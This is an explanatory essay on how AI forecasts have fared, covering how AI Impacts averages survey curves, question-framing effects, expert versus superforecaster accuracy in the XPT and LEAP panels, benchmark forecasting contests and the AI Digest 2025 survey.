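AI Impacts calculates its headline year from curves fitted to each respondent's forecasts, rather than by taking the median of their dates. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 70. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to these pairs, which gives a smooth curve for the probability that HLMI will have arrived by any given time. A gamma distribution starts at zero and has a long right tail, which suits waiting times. It has only two adjustable parameters, so the curve usually passes near the three points rather than exactly through them.

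The analysts then average the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline year is the point at which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers put a 50% chance at 10, 20 and 200 years, respectively, and each one's forecast follows the simplest kind of gamma distribution, F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the researcher's own 50% date. The median of their dates is 20 years and the mean is 77, but the averaged curve reaches 50% after about 25.5 years. If the third researcher had said 2,000 years instead of 200, the mean would rise to 677 years, but the averaged curve would reach 50% only slightly later, at about 28.6. Averaging the curves gives extreme answers some influence without letting a few of them determine the result.

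The choice of method can matter with real data too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in 2016 for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 100 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2136, 120 years after the survey. Some of this difference may come from the question format, as the 100-year figure appears to include only people who were asked for a number of years. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that Tom Adamczewski had reworked the analysis of the 2023 data and released code that lets anyone try other methods.

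An averaged curve also can't show how much people agree. The 2023 curve would reach 10% by 2027, as it did, if every respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by then, or if a tenth of them were certain of it and everyone else ruled it out. Grace and colleagues plotted a random sample of the individual curves, which differed greatly. The uncertainty band around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part, which made the average more precise even though opinions hadn't converged.

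### Different questions, different dates

The gap between HLMI and full automation was 56 years in the latest survey, down from 69 years in 2023. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, yet respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance only by 2037.

AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the people answering them. The questions that came before may have mattered more. People in the full-automation group first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and predicted when that would happen. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date for all occupations. Only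 the HLMI question included the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, but it is hard to see how that could explain a gap of decades. Grace and colleagues mention both differences as possible causes.

A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts asks half its respondents how many years it will be until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both questions are about the same forecast, so the answers should be similar. But in 2023, a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away for respondents asked for years and 34 years away for those asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

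If researchers had a settled belief about when HLMI would arrive, both question formats should have produced the same date. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Most of the others were probably working out an answer as they filled in the survey and taking cues from the question. So the headline date depends partly on how AI Impacts divided respondents between the formats. The 2023 headline date would have been about 2040 if everyone had been asked for years, and about 2057 if everyone had been asked for probabilities.

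Non-experts are even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. Training in AI and mathematics may make survey respondents less prone to such swings, but Grace's team didn't test this.

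### What the survey team says in reply

Grace and colleagues agree that such large framing effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the aggregate forecasts. They still think the forecasts are useful, partly because the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. Averaging helps in this way when errors fall in different directions and cancel out. If a question format shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, adding respondents doesn't reduce the resulting error.

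AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that nobody can avoid guessing about the future. A government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already relying on some view of what will happen, usually without stating it. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones. She also says that the surveys, even if their forecasts are inaccurate, disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

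This is a reasonable defence of running the surveys, but it does little to justify quoting 2042 as though researchers had calculated it. The change between surveys is probably more informative than any single date, because the team has kept the questions almost identical since 2016. In 2023, even the question format that produces later dates gave 34 years, compared with 37 for the two formats combined a year earlier. Opinion had clearly shifted, but it is harder to know how much of the shift came from evidence, because the survey followed a year of public excitement and alarm that began with the launch of ChatGPT.

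### Checking the nearer milestones

The surveys also include individual tasks, for which forecasts should be easier to check. The 2023 survey included 39, from folding laundry to winning the Putnam mathematics competition, and respondents gave all but six at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They gave several at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without human help.

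AI Impacts first asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016. By the later surveys, forecasts had moved earlier for three of them and later for the other 15. This suggests that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about specific tasks, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved earlier. For occupations, respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected machines to be able to replace surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople later than the 2016 respondents had, but they expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers sooner.

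But a later forecast doesn't prove that the earlier one was wrong. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 in the survey, whether or not its team thought AI could already do it. The fitted curves start on the day of the survey, so a task that had become feasible in 2018 would still get a date after 2023. If this happened with several of the 18 tasks, the 2016 forecasts were better than they appear.

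The tasks are also hard to score because "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. If no laboratory has done a task, that may only mean that nobody tried. For example, one task is to beat humans at Go after playing only as many games as a human champion has played, and a laboratory could be capable of this but see no reason to spend money on it. Scorers would then have to estimate what a laboratory could have done, and people who disagree about AI progress will tend to disagree about that too.

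The forecasts also imply an order in which AI will reach milestones, which is easier to compare with events. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing unsolved problem. AI has advanced faster in mathematics than this suggested, reaching silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold-medal standard a year later. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so these results don't settle the forecast about research, but they are hard to reconcile with mathematics lagging 20 years behind fiction.

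### Who answers, and who doesn't

The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had.

The objection mainly concerns the surveys' most quoted result, the estimated chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median respondent gave a 5% chance in 2023. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio. These figures would be too high if people who worry about AI were much more likely to respond.

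Grace has several good answers to the concern that people worried about AI risk were more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team paid participants about $50, which should attract some people without strong feelings about the subject. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so the questions about extinction can't have made many people quit. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk was still 5%.

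That last check shows that committed worriers didn't produce the 2023 median. It can't show what the 85% who didn't respond believe, but Grace has information about who some of them were. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of those invited, so this can't have changed the results much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. Those who did respond expected HLMI sooner than others, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

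Having few respondents from leading AI companies could push the date in the same direction if staff at those companies share their bosses' expectations. Industry staff on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered much like the other experts, which suggests the effect could be small, though the panel's "industry" group also includes people from outside the leading companies.

Surveys that recruit people differently can give a very different impression. Playtech reports that 22.3% of respondents to the Cybernews poll said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, for a total of 66%. But 52.4% also said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said both that it requires one and that AGI already exists or will within five years. This looks like another case of people answering each question separately, although it is possible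 to expect a fundamental breakthrough within five years.

A group chosen for its involvement in AI safety is even more alarmed. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at two of these companies, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews can't show what lab staff in general think. Nanda's lower bound is also the median answer in the 2024 survey, which suggests that some views fairly common among researchers sound extreme in an interview.

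Forecast dates seem to depend less on who is asked than on which question they are asked. Grace and colleagues compare their results with forecasts made at about the same time by the forecasting group Samotsvety (a median of 2043), Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI safety (2040), and Holden Karnofsky (2060). These forecasters had very different backgrounds and were forecasting somewhat different milestones, but their dates are within 20 years of each other. The two wordings in the 2023 survey, put to the same population of researchers, produced dates 69 years apart.

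### Always about twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The same range recurred over several decades, which suggests that many people chose a date soon enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few would check, instead of estimating when human-level AI would arrive.

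Armstrong and Sotala's data had serious problems. Most of the predictions came from people who had chosen to publish one, and someone who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to write about it. This could produce a cluster of fairly near dates even if researchers in general held a wide range of views. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', but this finding rested on a spreadsheet error, which they acknowledged. The error affected that comparison and doesn't refute the clustering.

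The AI Impacts surveys are a better test because the team invites everyone it can reach from a defined group. If researchers habitually said "about twenty years", the number of years ahead would stay roughly constant and the date would keep moving later. Instead, the average forecast for HLMI fell from 45 years ahead in 2016 to 18 in 2024, and the date moved 19 years earlier. The averages in the first two surveys were also well outside the 15–25 year range. Individual answers could still cluster in that range without the averages showing it.

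Some researchers may well give a number near twenty out of habit when asked how many years away HLMI is, and the 2023 responses give this idea some support. People who could name any number of years put HLMI 17 years ahead, which is within Armstrong and Sotala's range, while people who had to assign probabilities to fixed dates put it 34 years ahead.

The last two surveys' forecasts, 24 and 18 years ahead, also fall inside the range, so they don't show whether researchers are making a real estimate or repeating a familiar number. A survey at the end of 2028 could show which, because researchers who still expected HLMI in 2042 would put it 14 years away, while those repeating a familiar number would again put it about 18 years away, in about 2046.

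## Who was more accurate in tournaments, experts or superforecasters?

Most of the dates AI researchers give in surveys are too far off to check, but tournaments include questions about nearer events. The best direct comparison of experts with superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The experts were more accurate on AI, though both groups underestimated the pace of progress. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

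### Betting on benchmarks

People had started forecasting some of the same AI tests for money a year earlier. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested how well a system could recognise actions in videos and classify pictures altered to mislead it. Steinhardt reviews the first two years of forecasts in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023).

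Between 60 and 70 people answered through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the crowd made these forecasts. The crowd expected it to reach 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly fast. But Google's Minerva model nearly reached that score in the first year. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. Progress on recognizing altered pictures was slower than the crowd expected.

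Hypermind's forecasters had some excuses. Prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and the software limited how wide a range they could enter. Google also happened to publish Minerva's score on the day of the deadline, and if it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But better-paid forecasters were surprised too. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, and the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

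In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the second year. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both fairly near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, and Hypermind's forecasters came last. They did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far above their range. Their median for MMLU had been 72.5% in July, when Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining the strengths of two existing systems should already give 74.2%, and they had another month to respond.

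Steinhardt also tried to rank the participants in the institute's 2022 tournament, who had forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 but not for 2023. He took each group's 95th percentile, the score the group gave AI only a 5% chance of beating. He then looked up how likely the Metaculus crowd, which had an extra year of information, thought AI was to beat that score.

| Chance of AI beating the group's 95th percentile, according to Metaculus | MATH | MMLU |
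|---|---|---|
| Experts | about 15% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | about 25% | 50% |

Both groups look overconfident on this measure, and the superforecasters look worse. Steinhardt therefore ranked the experts behind Metaculus and himself, but ahead of the superforecasters. The ranking is provisional at best, because it compares the groups with another crowd's opinion instead of an outcome. Steinhardt was also grading a contest he had entered, and he acknowledges that it had only two questions.

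Small details of the rules could have changed how accurate forecasters looked, too. The researchers who set the 69.6% record on MATH had another method that improved performance by about 10 points, but the contest rules excluded it because of its training data. Some well-informed people also chose not to forecast on some questions. One participant in both contests commented that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score months before the public did.

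Steinhardt changed his opinion of experts after the second year. After the first, he had thought, partly from informal hallway conversations, that AI researchers would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave formal probabilities and could win small prizes, and he suspects that the extra effort made them more accurate. Researchers who agree to take part in a tournament may also know more about the subject than those who don't.

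MATH is no longer much use for comparing AI systems or forecasters, because by 2025 leading models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset of it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the XPT had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts came from several fields related to catastrophic risk, so only some worked on AI.

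Karger and colleagues argued in March 2022 that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-run events that can stand in for the long-run ones are hard to find. The institute therefore rewarded participants both for their own accuracy and for giving reasons that made others more accurate.

The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

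Because the groups talked to each other, their final forecasts weren't independent. If an expert persuaded a superforecaster to raise an estimate, any gain in accuracy counted in the superforecasters' favour. The superforecasters' forecasts for MATH suggest that these discussions, or having more time to read, made a difference. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%, only five points above the score Minerva had just achieved. Their later forecasts were much higher. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

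The experts' forecasts for MATH were already higher than the superforecasters' in the first stage. Steinhardt points out that this may be because the experts had heard about Minerva, a result Google published close to the deadline for first forecasts. Knowing the latest results is an advantage of expertise, but it is a different skill from judging what will happen next, and a generalist can catch up by reading the right papers.

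### What the 38 resolved questions showed

In September 2025 the institute published a study of the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened. (QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text.)

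| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad figures are ordinary probabilities of an event. The other three appear to be the chances of a score at least as high as the one AI reached, because nobody would give a 43.5% chance to one exact score. A forecaster with no bias would average about 50% on such a measure. So the experts were nearly right about QuALITY, and the MMLU and MATH results were in the top quarter or so of what they expected. Only the Olympiad result greatly surprised them. The superforecasters greatly underestimated the MATH and MMLU results as well as the Olympiad one.

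Despite this, the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions when the institute judged experts on questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the gap wasn't statistically significant. The educated members of the public whom the institute also tested trailed the median participant by ten times that gap.

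The groups could differ in accuracy on AI and still be equally accurate overall because AI was a small part of the test. Suppose superforecasters were half a standard deviation worse than experts on four of the 38 questions. Being just 0.06 standard deviations better on each of the other 34 would make up the difference. The experts were in fact further off on hydrogen and carbon capture, where both groups were too optimistic.

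Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field. This could explain part of the experts' advantage on AI, which moved quickly, and would have made them less accurate on climate technology, which didn't. This is a guess, since it rests on only two fields.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the largest accuracy gap between groups. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change forecast, which individual participants did not, but the medians did not beat trend extrapolation. In 2022, the median forecast of a mixed crowd would probably have been more accurate than a single AI expert's forecast.

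The superforecasters' four low AI forecasts are weak evidence that superforecasters are worse at forecasting AI in general, because all four outcomes depended on progress in language models. Steinhardt's ranking adds little confirmation, because it judges the same people's forecasts for two of the same benchmarks. The results do show that the experts had a better idea in 2022 of where language models were heading. The study also found almost no relation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100.

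More of the XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including questions about American spending on computing research and how many people in rich countries are working. These outcomes depend on much more than progress in language models, so they should test the two groups more broadly.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT recorded what people believed in one year. In LEAP, which the institute has run since summer 2025, the same people answer new questions every month and sometimes answer old ones again. The experts include staff of research organisations such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI. About 1,400 members of the public also take part. Most of them were unusually engaged participants in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the American population.

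In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the forecasts were made. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

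A reader pointed out in reply that the hard section had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Scores on so few problems depend a lot on luck. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average still has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. Several companies test their models, and the question counts the best result on any set, so the chance of a lucky record is higher than 5%.

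The median forecast was still poor, because forecasters should have predicted a higher number for a record that has to be set only once. But the jump from 7% to 33% came from only four extra problems, too few to show that AI improved as much as the percentages suggest. Some panelists had expected much more than the median, including a quarter of the superforecasters, who predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

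In the spring 2026 survey, panelists predicted when the best 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

The experts' date is odd given their median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so if AI reaches eight hours during 2030, each doubling takes two and a half to three years, compared with about seven months in their forecast for 2026. The superforecasters' medians also imply a slowdown after 2026, but a much milder one, with a doubling every ten to twenty months. Medians of separate questions can come from different people, so perhaps few experts expect such a sudden change of pace. It seems more likely that many of them answered each question without checking it against the other.

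The superforecasters' median date for AGI was also slightly earlier than the experts', unlike in the XPT. In the late 2025 survey, the institute still found that experts usually predicted more progress when the two groups disagreed.

The superforecasters changed their minds faster than the experts on a question that panelists answered in summer 2025 and again the next spring. They rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

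Level 9 is close to the usual definition of transformative AI. In the spring survey, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 31.5%. The median dates for AGI, around 2050, therefore make a change on the scale of agriculture within fourteen years seem less likely than the panel thinks it is.

### Disagreement inside the groups

The difference between experts and superforecasters is small compared with the differences among experts. There are two reasons why a group's forecasts can be spread out. Each person may be unsure, and people may also disagree about the most likely outcome. Statisticians can separate the two:

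total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and roughly half from each expert's own uncertainty. If an expert's own forecast for some milestone has a standard deviation of ten years, the experts' central dates will typically also have a standard deviation of about ten years.

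For AGI, the median expert's 25% and 75% dates (2039 and 2065) are 26 years apart, while the experts' and superforecasters' medians are only three years apart. Knowing that an expert made a forecast therefore helps very little in predicting its date, and replacing one expert with another could easily change the date more than replacing the whole expert group with superforecasters.

The institute hopes to identify the most accurate panelists on questions like the coding one, and then see what they believe about other subjects. That could be more useful than another comparison of group averages, provided it uses enough unrelated questions. So far the reports on LEAP mostly present forecasts, with occasional comparisons to new results, and don't yet rank the groups by accuracy. The ninth survey covered risks from AI, such as cybercrime and growing authoritarianism. The Forecasting Research Institute's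 *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, in which panelists forecast possible benefits, including longer lives and greater wealth.

People have also argued about whether the institute summarises the panel's answers fairly. In the fifth survey, superforecasters predicted when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that "bullish" is the wrong word for their answers and that the full report is more cautious than the institute's blog post. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how soon people expect AI to replace them.

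### What did 23% mean?

A more serious dispute concerned the 23% figure for "rapid" progress, which the institute at first reported as a probability. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, it can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours.

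Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened by the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario, but a predicted share of votes can be very different from the probability that the scenario happens.

Two experts can expect the same share of a panel to vote for "rapid" progress even if one thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She trusts the panel to recognise it, and expects 95% of members to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. On average, she should expect a share of 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 23%. Another expert puts the chance at only 5% but has less faith in the panel. He expects 80% to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, so his expected share is 0.05 × 0.80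 + 0.95 × 0.20, which is also 23%.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores this question by squared error, so a panelist does best by giving the average share she expects. Under absolute error, she would do best by giving her median. The first expert would then answer 5% and the second 20%, even though the first thought rapid progress was more likely.

Few people are likely to have done these calculations in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and a superforecaster who took part later admitted that he had misread the question. The 23% therefore probably mixes predicted votes with personal probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

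Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the problem. A blogger who writes as titotal raised it with the institute, which corrected both its report and the post that had introduced the panel.

One of the institute's researchers defended asking about votes on the grounds that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, while the panel's vote will be a definite number that forecasts can be scored against. This is a good reason to ask about votes, but the institute could also have asked panelists for their own probabilities, as critics suggested, even if it couldn't score them.

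Critics also objected that the slow scenario already involves a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower option to choose. The institute's researchers replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If panelists disagree that much about what AI can do today, that disagreement may explain some of the differences in their forecasts.

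The mistake affected one of the 18 questions in the institute's first report on the panel. It didn't affect the AGI forecasts, because the AGI question asked for the probability of a majority vote instead of a share of the votes.

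## How well do open surveys and crowd platforms forecast AI?

Open surveys and crowd platforms accept forecasts from anyone, so nobody has to decide who counts as an expert. But the participants choose themselves, and people who volunteer to forecast AI usually have strong opinions about it. On questions that closed within a year, these crowds have predicted benchmark scores fairly well, but revenue and public opinion much less well. Their best-known forecasts, the AGI dates on Metaculus, are harder to judge.

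### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, asked its readers to predict what would happen in 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

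| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the start of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
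| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times twelve. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution.)

The respondents correctly expected rapid progress on all five benchmarks. Their combined forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, though luck played a large part. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored 24% on the benchmark. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result among people who had already answered, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. Pooling the two groups happened to nearly cancel out these errors.

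The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The survey also listed the best score as 35%, because its organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for an OpenAI model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

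SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since earlier analyses had found error rates of 5–10%. But in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that solved the problems honestly may therefore have been unable to reach the forecast score of 88%.

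The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, again partly because of an outdated starting point. The survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which gave a combined baseline of $4.7 billion for the three companies. Epoch AI estimates that their combined figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to reach 3.4 times its starting value, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because respondents underestimated growth, as revenue rose to 4.8 times its true starting value.

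A prediction of no change would have been more accurate than the crowd's forecast of public concern about AI. Some respondents expected job losses and worries about AI safety to make AI a leading political issue within the year. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a small round number.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do so, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But in May 2025 the organisers had said they couldn't settle the weapons question, because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system.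 Without that question the average is 0.14, so a single judgment about resolution decides whether the crowd beat a coin toss. (OpenAI dropped its persuasion rating altogether, so nobody could score a fourth question.)

### What 421 volunteers can show

Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About 73% said they had worked on or studied AI, but four-fifths of those had done so for five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, although this survey's definition covered only cognitive tasks and was easier to meet than AI Impacts' definition. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

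These views are common among people who work on AI safety, and much less common elsewhere. When AI Impacts surveyed published researchers in December 2024, while the AI Digest survey was open, their date for HLMI was 2042. Recruiting more people through the same newsletter would not make the two samples more alike. The AI Digest survey therefore can't show what researchers or the public believe, but we can use it to test whether people who expect transformative AI soon make sensible forecasts about the next year, and their forecasts on benchmarks were sensible.

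Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the organisers' accuracy scale, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, the early group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the late group averaged 0.059. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

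One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards HLMI, which a year of benchmark results can't settle.

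The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for that date. But people with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, which is a good reason to resist that inference.

Three of the project's staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are good results for people known for expecting fast progress, though each man's worst error was an overestimate on one of the benchmarks. Lifland also took part but stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved.

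### Ajeya Cotra's record

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, reviewed all her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before OpenAI announced o3. She had also predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little better than the median forecast. At first she thought she had mistaken annualised revenue for the year's total, which was close to $17 billion. She then realised she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading would have made no difference. She came third despite these errors, which shows how few people foresaw the revenue growth.

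In January 2026 she published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record was then just under five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case the faster recent pace continued. A few weeks later METR, where she now works, estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours), but she concluded from it that 24 was too low. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

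She also listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about 20%. When Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them on 13 August, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. A Claude model had finished a Pokémon game, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI could probably do a third, making a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph request. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and it seemed on track to make a coherent four-minute film.

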